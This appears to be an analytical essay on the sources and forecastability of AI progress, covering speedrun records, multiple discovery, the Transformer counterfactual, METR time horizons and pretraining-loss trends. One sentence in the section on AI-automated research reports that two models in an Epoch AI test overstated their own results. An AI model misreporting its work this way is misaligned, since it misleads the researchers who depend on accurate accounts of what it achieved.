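| Depth | Deep and breakthrough | 1.5 times | 11% |
| Origin | Imported from a paper or software library | 6.7 times | 55% |
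| Origin | Adapted from existing work | 3.0 times | 32% |
| Origin | Invented for the speedrun | 1.6 times | 14% |

Nearly nine tenths of the speed-up thus came from fairly ordinary changes. In one example, *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* notes that several attention heads often learn to look only at the previous word. Attention uses a lot of compute for such a simple task, so the contestants added a part that does it with less.

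However, METR's ratings describe the step that the contestant took, not the work behind it. Record 12 gained 30% by adopting FlexAttention, a new tool for computing attention efficiently. METR counted this as shallow, although the tool itself was sophisticated. The first 20 records mostly applied published techniques to an old design, while one in three of the later records was an invention. The large share of imported ideas shows how quickly a competitor can catch up with known research, which may have been much harder to do originally.

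The contest also includes at least one large step. Record 3 introduced Muon, a new rule for adjusting the weights that rescales each adjustment so that no single direction dominates. METR rates it a breakthrough because developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later used it. Muon can account for only a small part of the 31-fold speed-up, since all the deep and breakthrough changes together contributed a factor of about 1.5. Adding up gains within a single contest misses Muon's importance, which comes mainly from its use elsewhere.

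The contest also favours small changes because every entry trains a small Transformer, so nobody could discover an advance that helps only at much larger scale. METR warns that some of the tricks may not work in large models. The record leaves out failed attempts, so it does not show how much effort each gain required.

Later records have taken a great many experiments. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two AI agents that spent two weeks on a separate track of the contest, scored by training steps instead of time. They made about 10,000 runs and cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, an improvement of 2%. The agents showed that a machine can find improvements by trial and error, but these were tiny compared with the early gains.

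### The innovations inside two large models

Large commercial models also combine many separate improvements. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 published innovations used to pretrain two open-weight models from 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

| Type of innovation | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
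| Spreading training over many chips | 9 | Dividing a network's layers among chips |
| Architecture | 8 | The Transformer |
| Cheaper or faster calculation | 7 | Arithmetic with fewer digits |
| Training process | 6 | AdamW |
| Data and tokens | 4 | Removing duplicate lines of text |
| Scaling laws | 2 | Chinchilla's split between model size and text |

At least one of the 36 innovations appeared in every year from 2017 to 2024, which suggests a steady supply. 21 of them appeared from 2022 to 2024, though developers tend to adopt and cite recent work. Nothing in the list suggests a five-year interval.

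But the list counts every innovation equally. The Transformer is one of 36 items and counts the same as removing duplicate lines, although it accounted for most of the progress in pretraining in the MIT experiments. Barnett left measuring each item's value to future research. The list also includes only published work, so it omits anything that leading companies kept secret.

Sixteen of the innovations spread training over more chips or reduce the computing power that the calculations need. This fits Patel and Han's suggestion that much of the work on models has aimed to make larger amounts of compute usable. A company that could afford 10,000 chips but had none of these techniques could not have trained such large models efficiently.

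Many of the innovations took little compute to develop. Barnett estimated that researchers could have made about half of them with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and that about half needed no more than eight H100 chips. All the experiments in the Transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly a fiftieth of GPT-2's training compute. These figures cover only published experiments, so the actual compute used was higher.

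Small improvements are getting more expensive, however. Among innovations that needed more than a trivial amount of compute, the compute used to develop each new one grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the compute a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold. Small improvements therefore now depend on growing budgets too, so a slowdown in spending would probably reduce their number as well as the size of new models.

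## Would the same advances have come without these systems?

In the MIT experiments, the change from LSTMs to Transformers accounted for 72% of the gains in pretraining efficiency up to 2023. That figure measures the value of the new design, but not whether the field needed this particular team to find it. If another team was about to publish something equivalent, the Transformer was a product of accumulated ideas and computing power, which supports the view that progress is cumulative. If nobody else was close, the field might have spent years more on recurrent networks, which supports the view that progress comes in a few leaps. The same test applies to AlexNet and ChatGPT.

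Nobody can rerun history to find out, but sociologists have spent a century studying the related question of how often people independently make the same discovery.

### Multiple discovery

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any one inventor. Kelly (2010) quotes their example of the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have invented: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

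The American sociologist Robert Merton wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. He had gone further in a 1961 paper, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, where he called all discoveries "in principle multiples" and said that the ones with a single discoverer needed special explanation. But he thought a scientific genius does the work of many lesser scientists, so losing one would delay discoveries without preventing them.

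Dean Keith Simonton, a psychologist, doubted that the lists supported inevitability. If circumstances forced a discovery, many people should make it, and cases with four or five independent discoverers should be common. In fact, pairs outnumber all the larger groups put together, and discoveries with only one known discoverer outnumber all the multiples. The counts resemble a Poisson distribution, which describes how often an unlikely event happens when it has many chances to happen. If the average discovery has μ independent discoverers, the share with exactly *k* of them is

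e^(−μ) × μ^*k* / *k*!

With μ set to 1 as an illustration, the shares are as follows.

| Independent discoverers | Share of possible discoveries |
|---|---|
| 0 | 37% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 18% |
| 3 | 6% |
| 4 or more | 2% |

Simonton, in *Select Publication Abstracts*, reports that a Poisson distribution predicted almost all the variation in the counts from Merton's list and from Ogburn and Thomas's. In a later test on 579 multiples (discoveries made independently by more than one person) and 789 scientists and inventors, chance explained the evidence best, and the spirit of the times came second. He concluded that luck matters too much for either inevitability or great genius to be a tenable theory.

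In this illustration, more than a third of the possible discoveries are never made, which counts against the idea that discoveries are inevitable. But 42% of those that are made have a second discoverer, so losing the first would only delay them.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025) dispute the Poisson fit in *Is Science Inevitable?* They searched millions of journal articles for influential papers that had displaced an older one, meaning that later researchers tended to cite the new paper without the old. They counted papers that displaced the same predecessor as multiples. Some discoveries had far more discoverers than a Poisson distribution would predict, and the same long tail appeared in Merton's and Simonton's own collections. This would be expected if some problems attract many more researchers than others, because the Poisson fit uses a single average for all discoveries. Li and colleagues think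 the finding undermines Merton's mathematics but supports his main claim. However, they define multiples loosely, counting Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's work on the structure of DNA as independent of James Watson and Francis Crick's, although Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's data.

### Are the multiples really the same?

The famous lists of "multiples", discoveries that more than one person made independently, include many whose versions differ in substance. Simonton (2018), in *Is isolation or networking the pathway to genius?*, notes that Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, but in radically different versions, and that Newton's was so cumbersome that it held back abstract mathematics in England for more than a century. He also thinks steam turbine designs differed so much that calling them one invention makes the word "multiple" meaningless.

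Other inventions were not independent. The English optician John Dollard patented a lens free of colour distortion in 1758 after learning that someone else had already made one.

Even if others would have made the same advances, they might have made them much later. In one study that Simonton describes, a fifth of independent discoveries of the same thing came within a year of each other, while more than a third came ten or more years apart. Ten years may be short in the history of science, but at the growth rate of recent decades, the compute used to train AI models increases more than a millionfold in that time.

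The lists also don't show how common multiples are, because nobody compiles the discoveries that had no duplicate. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure the rate properly. A 1966 survey of 1,947 academics implied that rivals beat researchers to about 2.5% of their projects. In structural biology, where nearly every finished protein model goes into one database, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer.

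Clancy uses these rates to forecast whether someone else would eventually publish an idea. At 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is 54–67%. Important ideas attract more competition, and at 10% a year that chance falls to 12%. He concludes that other researchers are likely to find ideas that look important in advance, but much less likely to find those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards.

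The Cold War was closer to an experiment, because it partly cut off Soviet mathematicians from American ones for decades. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When contact resumed, he found that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems.

### How close were the rivals?

Dan Cireșan's networks, which were nearly equivalent to AlexNet, had won smaller contests a year earlier. No other team tried a deep network in the 2012 ImageNet contest, so AlexNet's victory that year was not inevitable. But the data and hardware were easy to get, so somebody would probably have tried one within a year or two, and the contest would have made the result just as hard to ignore. This is good evidence that the breakthrough came from accumulated progress, though Krizhevsky, Sutskever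 and Hinton deserve some credit for when it happened.

The Transformer is a harder case. The 2016 attention model without recurrence also came from Google, so it doesn't count as independent. Facebook's convolutional translator, ConvS2S, does, and it appeared only weeks before the Transformer. The two systems were a multiple, meaning the same discovery made independently, if the discovery was translation that trains in parallel, but not if it was translation that connects words only by attention. Simonton's objection about steam turbines, that broader labels produce more multiples, applies here. The broad description favours the cumulative view and the narrow one favours the few-leaps view, so how much the designs differed matters more than the label.

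ChatGPT was the easiest of the three to replace. Google and Meta already had their own chatbots, and OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. If OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, the public would probably have had a comparable chatbot within a year.

### The price of staying with LSTMs

For the Transformer, a rough calculation is possible from the LSTM's compute gap, which Gundlach and colleagues put at 77 times in 2017 and 352 times in 2023, and the 4.1-fold yearly growth in training compute. If *G* is the gap, the number of years of growth needed to cover it is

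ln *G* / ln 4.1

This gives 3.1 years for 2017 (4.34 / 1.41) and 4.2 years for 2023 (5.86 / 1.41). An LSTM trained with a typical 2023 budget would therefore have predicted text about as well as a Transformer trained with a 2019 budget.

Catching up would have taken longer than 4.2 years because the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. With the exponents from the same experiments (0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer), an LSTM would need 352^(0.093/0.067), or about 3,400, times the compute to match a 2023 Transformer. At 4.1-fold growth a year, that would take 5.8 years, so the LSTM would have caught up to the 2023 Transformer in 2029.

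Other estimates of the Transformer's advantage give shorter delays. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate of 20 to 50 times at about 10¹⁹ FLOP, which corresponds to a delay of 2.1 to 2.8 years. Ho and colleagues fitted a 7.2-fold gain to published results, which would mean a delay of only 1.4 years.

### Other designs could have filled the gap

These figures all assume that researchers would have had nothing better than a plain LSTM, so they are closer to an upper bound on the delay. The field was already looking for a replacement. ConvS2S was available in 2017, and other designs would have followed.

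LSTMs might also have improved. The MIT team tested a generic version that would have been available in 2012 and left out later variants. Without the Transformer, much of the effort that went into learning to scale it would have gone into LSTMs or something else. Researchers also disagree about whether architecture affects how quickly error falls as compute increases. A 2021 study of speech models found that error fell faster for Transformers than for LSTMs, as the MIT team found for text, but several other studies the team cites found little difference between architectures.

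The best-developed alternatives to the Transformer are state-space models. Like a recurrent network, a state-space model carries a memory of fixed size through the text, but it updates that memory by a simpler rule, so chips can process a whole training passage in parallel. In the project that Jack Morris cited, a state-space model matched a BERT-like Transformer on the same data. Mamba, the best-known state-space language model, appeared in December 2023. Its developers reported that a version with about 3 billion parameters outperformed Transformers of the same size.

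These results show that a good language model doesn't have to be a Transformer. They are weaker evidence of how soon such a model would have appeared if the Transformer hadn't been invented. Mamba came more than six years after the Transformer, and its developers could use data, software and training methods that others had refined on Transformers. But because the Transformer already worked, far fewer people were looking for other designs than would have been without it.

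Using Clancy's rates, the chance that another team would have found a design equivalent to the Transformer within four years is 34% at 10% a year and 76% at 30% a year. The true rate was probably higher than 10%, because translation was a valuable problem and at least two large companies were trying to remove recurrence from translation models. But the Transformer's full advantage showed only at scales that nobody had reached in 2017, so it partly belongs with the ideas whose importance becomes clear only later.

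By 2026 the alternatives had mostly been combined with the Transformer instead of replacing it, as in Qwen3-Next, which mixes attention with fixed-size memory. In February 2026 Sam Altman told students at Stanford that he would bet there was another architecture to find, with a gain as big as the Transformer's over LSTMs. The Transformer's dominance doesn't prove that nothing else could have done the job. Chip designers and programmers have spent years adapting their work to it, so companies have little reason to switch to a rival that merely matches it.

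### Money follows results

The estimate could also be too low, because it assumes that spending would have grown just as fast without the Transformer. With weaker results, companies might have spent less. Closing the 77-fold gap would have taken 4.0 years if compute had grown threefold a year instead of 4.1-fold, 6.3 years if it had grown twofold a year, and 12.5 years if companies had relied on Moore's law alone.

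Without the Transformer, training compute would probably still have grown faster than Moore's law. It was growing at about the same rate before 2017, when image recognition and games gave companies other reasons to invest. But a research budget could cover the early growth from a few chips to a few hundred, while the largest training runs of 2023 needed investors who had already seen impressive language models. Weaker results would therefore have reduced spending most in the later years.

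Gundlach and colleagues measured compute, not training time, so their ratios also understate the LSTM's disadvantage. An LSTM reads one word at a time, so a very large one would have taken much longer to train than a Transformer that used the same number of operations.

Without the Transformer, a delay of one to four years seems the most reasonable guess. It would have been about one year if a design like ConvS2S had scaled well or another team had soon found self-attention. It would have been closer to four if the field had stayed with LSTMs for several years, and a loss of investment could have made it longer.

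## Can the pace of progress be forecast?

Trends can be easier to forecast than particular breakthroughs. Anyone who extended the growth in training compute from GPT-3 would have predicted the compute used to train GPT-4, nearly three years later, to within a factor of two. But nobody could have learned from a chart of training compute in 2016 that researchers were about to replace recurrent networks, or what they would use instead.

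### How a leap can vanish into a smooth curve

Suppose that training compute grows fourfold a year and that somebody then finds a method with a one-off tenfold gain. The method is worth

ln 10 / ln 4 = 1.66

years of ordinary growth in compute. Everyday improvements in methods make the leap look smaller still. If they also save a factor of 2.8 a year, which is what halving the required compute every eight months comes to, the leap is worth slightly less than one year.

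A tenfold leap is hard to see on a chart. Compute that grows fourfold a year increases about a millionfold in ten years. The leap raises this to ten millionfold, so it accounts for only a seventh of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If it comes halfway through the decade, a straight line fitted to the whole period is off by at most a factor of about three, or ten months of growth. Individual models often lie further from the trend than that. A smooth curve is therefore poor evidence against the view that progress comes from a few leaps, and a forecaster can get the trend right without foreseeing any of the advances behind it.

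The research group AI Impacts searched the history of technology for leaps big enough to break a trend, and measured each by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it delivered at once. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2020) lists ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, that clearly brought more than a century's progress on some measure, and 53 others that were smaller or less certain. AlexNet did not count as a jump of even ten years.

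The contest's winning scores support that verdict. At the 2011 rate, AlexNet's gain equaled about four years of progress, or about five if progress is measured by proportional cuts in the error rate. However, the contest had only one earlier year-on-year change for comparison, which is weak evidence of a trend.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend in AI capabilities is METR's time horizon. METR measured how long skilled people took on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then tested AI models on the same tasks. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the easiest set consists of 66 single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, and experts get eight hours for the hardest set. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes people, not the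 model.

METR finds the horizon by fitting an S-shaped curve, which one can write as

chance of success = σ(*k* × ln(*h* / *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon, *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the function that turns scores into probabilities in RLHF. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The writer Benjamin Todd gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours at 50% success and one hour at 80% in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Those two points make *k* about 0.53, which implies a chance of success of about 94% on a four-minute task.

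Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists these 50% horizons:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* found that o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max each reached their task lengths one to three months ahead of that forecast. METR revised the test in 2026, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. According to the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, the doubling time on the revised test was about four months for models released since 2024 and about three for those released in 2025 alone. Lee's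 figures also show the doubling time falling, from about 6.3 months between GPT-4 and o1 to about 3.4 months between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6.

The LessWrong post predicts that the faster pace will end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute. If so, two years of fast doubling would leave models with time horizons about ten times longer than under the old trend, putting them about two years ahead of it. Progress would then continue at the old speed. A comment in *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* also describes the speed-up as a one-time effect but estimates the gain at less than a year.

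Forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time used. According to Marcus in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, horizons had reached about 16 hours with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Reaching a working month, or about 167 hours, would require 3.4 more doublings, which would take two years at the seven-month pace and one year at the recent pace.

The measurements are also getting less certain as fewer tasks remain hard for the models. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, more than two years of progress on the original trend, so Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether the latest jump was real or a statistical artefact.

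Other critics question what the horizon means. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that a computer can score every task, that no task involves working with others, and that few penalize mistakes. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. Marcus adds that 50% success is a low bar for useful work. These objections mainly apply to the level of the curve. If the tasks are always ten times easier than real work of the same length, every horizon is ten times too long but the doubling time is still correct.

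A more serious objection for forecasting concerns the slope of the METR trend. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the extrapolations with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly than the METR trend would imply. METR uses tasks that a computer can check, and developers train their models hardest on such tasks. Progress on messier work may therefore be slower.

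### Epoch AI's test of rival curves

Time horizons cover one kind of work, so Epoch AI also follows a broader index. The idea behind it comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Any single test is useful for only a few years, because early models score almost nothing and later ones almost everything. The team joined 38 tests together by giving each model a capability *C* and each test a difficulty *D*, and assuming that

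score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*))

where α sets how widely the difficulty of a test's questions varies. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Models that took several of the same tests link the tests to each other, so the method can compare two models that share no test at all.

Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted a measure of capability to 1,324 scores from 179 models. The capability of the best available model rose in a roughly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year. They extended the line three years, to October 2028, and converted the result into a time horizon of 17 weeks of human work, with an uncertainty range of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

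The straight line contained a jump. Their scores for OpenAI's models were as follows.

| Model | Released | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.60 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.77 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 2.28 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.51 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.65 |

OpenAI's models gained 0.17 units in the 14 months before GPT-4o and 0.51 in the seven months after it. Competing models filled in some of the gap, which made the industry's progress look steadier than any one company's.

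By April 2026 there was enough data to test whether a straight line was still the best description of AI progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability. The curves ranged from a single straight line, the slowest, to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite date and so represents a "singularity". To avoid favouring curves that fit old data but predict poorly, the researchers fitted each curve to the earlier AI models only, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added another model and repeated the test.

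| Measure | What it covers | Acceleration? |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | Dozens of tests joined on one scale | Yes |
| METR's 50% time horizon | Software tasks | Yes |
| Combined mathematics index | Several mathematics tests | Yes |
| WeirdML | Unusual machine-learning problems, with five attempts and no outside tools | No |

Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, best described each of the three measures that sped up. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times faster. This fits the few-leaps view well, since a change of method shows up as a step and a new slope. But heavier reinforcement learning, longer answers and more compute per question all arrived within a few months of each other, so the test can't separate their effects.

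Epoch AI also found that several curves with steadily rising growth fit the data nearly as well as the two lines, but their forecasts for 2028 differ enormously. The data therefore support the claim that progress sped up, but not a particular growth rate. The finding may also not extend far beyond programming and mathematics, because most of the evidence comes from those fields. Scores on WeirdML, where recent training helps less, showed no acceleration, though only about a year of them came from before reasoning models.

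### OpenAI's record of 13 base models

Test scores depend on both how good the pretrained model is and how much developers draw out of it afterwards. The log-perplexity figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 cover pretraining alone. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, gave them for 13 base models (models after pretraining and before post-training), measured on code that the models had not seen in training. He wanted AI companies to use log-perplexity to set shared limits on development.

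The table below lists some of the values, with the finished models' capability scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI. The scores come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The third column is e^(−loss), assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | – |
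| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40.5% | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 40.5% | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 40.6% | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 41.6% | 137 |
| Model that began solving major open problems in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% | – |

The loss fell from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, then barely changed for almost three years, except with GPT-4.5, an unusually large model. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and dates the renewed improvement to GPT-5.3. In 2026 the loss dropped below 0.8.

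In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. They left out one other model, which was unreleased. A drop from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the old rate and less than one at the new rate.

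The rate of 0.022 is an average of a quick drop and a long plateau, so it describes neither period very well.

Forecasts from this record depend almost entirely on which rate of improvement one assumes will continue. Pachocki expects further "transformative" abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but does not claim to know what they will be. The loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of that range, in about five months at the new rate and in just over three years at the old one.

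The table shows a more basic problem with forecasting from the loss alone. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores rise from 127 to 149. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) found the same pattern at Anthropic, where three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Jared Kaplan, who also led the 2020 work on scaling laws, considers the loss an excellent predictor of a model's strength after pretraining, but it does not reflect the gains from later training.

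Test scores accelerated in 2024, but the loss was flat that year and did not accelerate until 2026. Someone watching only the loss in 2025 would have concluded that progress had nearly stopped.

### Why the loss fell in 2026

The simplest explanation is that delayed research and delayed compute arrived together. In 2025 the publication Transformer reported that OpenAI had too few chips for the next big step. The company had about 500,000 at the start of that year, and a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have tied up at least 200,000 chips that it also needed for experiments and for serving users. Reinforcement learning could improve models with less compute, so GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Many people in the industry expected the growth of pretraining to resume once new data centres opened, and it did.

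gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment on the METR analysis, fills in the dates. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman then described a model with the code name Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That is almost exactly where METR's line bends. GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later by gw's estimate, and the largest training runs usually take three or four months, so OpenAI had time for a few successive increases in scale. In gw's view this is the explanation that any other has to beat, and METR should have included it.

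The 2020 scaling law gives a rough check. If loss falls in proportion to compute to the power −0.05, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 needs (0.91 / 0.76)²⁰, or about 37 times the effective compute. At 4.1-fold growth a year, that is about two and a half years' worth, which is close to the length of the delay. (The calculation borrows an exponent from web text and ignores the minimum loss, and changing either could alter the answer a great deal.)

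Another possibility is that AI systems helped to design the new models. In a footnote, OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and in smaller part to automation. But it reports that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

The shape of the curve could also come partly from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, and that OpenAI admits the sample of held-out text is small. The record may also not be corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer that splits the same text into fewer tokens raises the average loss per token, even if the model predicts the text equally well. For example, if a passage of 100 tokens with an average loss of 0.91 became 95 tokens, the loss per token would rise to 0.96. An uncorrected change could have hidden real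 progress around 2024 and made the plateau look flatter than it was.

A pure artefact is less likely because a second company, Microsoft, has reached a similar level. Its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's own test with the same tokenizer. Microsoft put this score in the same range as that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft is, however, a close partner of OpenAI.

Delay is the best-supported explanation, since it fits OpenAI's own account of the cause, the public dates and the rough size of the fall. Extending the new slope would also be more misleading under this explanation than under any other. Once the backlog of two years' research runs out, the loss should return to a slower decline, unless AI's contribution has grown enough by then to replace the backlog.

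### Scoring forecasts of events

The roboticist Rodney Brooks is one of the few people who have made a dated forecast of an AI breakthrough that others can check. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (2022), Brooks explains that he published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 in response to what he saw as immense hype, and that he has scored them every year since. One was that the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would arrive no earlier than 2023 and certainly by 2027. New Savanna's *Rodney Brooks' most recent views on LLMs* (2024) quotes him as adding that someone was surely already working on it and had most likely published papers about it, but that he didn't know what it would be.

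Brooks later judged that the next big thing in AI had arrived by March 2023. *By March of 2023, it was clear that the next big thing* (signal, 2025), a forum post about his scorecard, takes its title from that judgement. If the next big thing was the large language model, he was also right that papers on it already existed, because the Transformer paper had appeared in June 2017.

Brooks's forecast succeeded, but the success is less impressive than it sounds, partly because the window was five years wide. If breakthroughs arrived at random, at an average rate of one every 5.08 years, the chance of none in the five years to the end of 2022 would be 37%, and the chance of at least one in the following five would be 63%. A forecast of this form would therefore come true by luck about 23% of the time. The success also depends on counting the public's reaction to ChatGPT instead of its launch,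 which came in November 2022, a month before the window opened.

The prediction is also hard to judge because Brooks did not name the next big thing in advance, so he and his readers could only decide afterwards what would count. In his 2022 scorecard, quoted in New Savanna (2022), he wrote that it would replace deep learning as the hot topic. Large language models are deep networks, so a strict judge could say that the prediction was still open in December 2026, with a year to run. It still has an advantage over the five-year extrapolation from the three milestones, because Brooks made it before ChatGPT existed.

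Forecasts of measurable quantities are easier to score. In October 2026 Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, made the largest errors. AI specialists came closer but still expected too little, and only the heads of AI companies expected slightly too much. Superforecasters had expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026. Todd estimated that it had reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself had forecast a score of 32% by the end of the year on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, but models had reached 94% by September.

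Forecast errors that are nearly all in the same direction suggest a common cause. Forecasters who extend a trend will all underestimate progress if the trend has steepened, as it did in 2024. Company leaders may look slightly better at forecasting than they are, since they knew about unreleased models and had a commercial reason to be optimistic anyway.

### Does AI research by AI change the timing?

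The forecasts so far mostly assume that people will keep doing most of the research. Pachocki thinks this could change quickly. For more than a year, OpenAI had tested its models on open problems in mathematics. When it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, the model began solving them one after another. Deep learning researchers have often missed simple ideas for years, so Pachocki considers a similarly rapid series of basic advances in pretraining conceivable as soon as 2027.

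Pachocki partly concedes a weakness in the analogy when he notes that deep learning relies more on experiments. A computer can check a finished proof quickly, but a new training method needs test runs, and the MIT experiments suggest that the most valuable methods show their full advantage only in large, expensive ones. If so, ideas might pile up faster than anyone could test them.

AI models did poorly on direct tests of inventive ability in 2026. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results. Two newer models came closer without matching the human method, but they already knew about it, so their results do not show that they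 could have invented it.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a similar comparison that METR ran on the NanoGPT speedrun. METR estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1% of speed-up, mostly on ideas that fail. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a version that people had already optimised heavily. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. The better models were good value for small improvements, but people were still cheaper for larger ones.

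Public records of discovery also showed an uneven effect. In August 2026 METR looked for changes of slope in three areas, in *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*:

- Discoveries of security flaws had accelerated sharply. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed 9 flaws in 2025 and 36 by late June 2026.
- Mathematics had probably accelerated, although progress was hard to measure. New papers in combinatorics roughly doubled between January and July 2026, but AI had solved only three problems from the standard lists.
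- Optimisation showed no clear acceleration. The seven records METR examined included the NanoGPT speedrun, a chess program and the theoretical cost of multiplying large matrices.

Mathematics advanced within months, as AI settled the Navier–Stokes problem and proved the Riemann hypothesis. Of the three, only the optimisation records had not changed, and they are the closest to research on training methods. METR found only five AI-attributed contributions to the speedrun, which together accounted for a fairly small share of its progress. But companies keep their best training methods secret, so an acceleration might not have appeared in public.

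METR, which had a closer look inside Anthropic, estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports METR's estimate that about 80% of the acceleration could come from the use of AI in research.

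nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, doubts this reading. OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. Each company therefore had one doubling, at a different time. Nobody credited AI assistance for OpenAI's, because the coding tools of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic's may be the same effect of reasoning training, arriving about a year later.

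Separating the two would require an estimate of how much AI actually helps researchers. In a survey early in 2026, Anthropic's researchers thought Claude Mythos made them about four times as productive. Todd preferred an outside estimate of 1.6, partly because an earlier METR study had found that programmers greatly overestimate the help they get. Because research also needs compute for experiments, he estimated that a 1.6-fold gain in productivity would speed up overall progress only about 1.2-fold. Todd made that estimate in spring 2026, and the models have improved since.

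Under the Poisson model, if AI assistance doubled the rate of breakthroughs, the chance of a new milestone by the end of 2027 would rise from 19% to 34%. A tenfold increase would raise it to 88%. But METR's doubling concerns the rate of improvement in test scores, and nobody has shown that new methods on the scale of the Transformer would also arrive twice as often.
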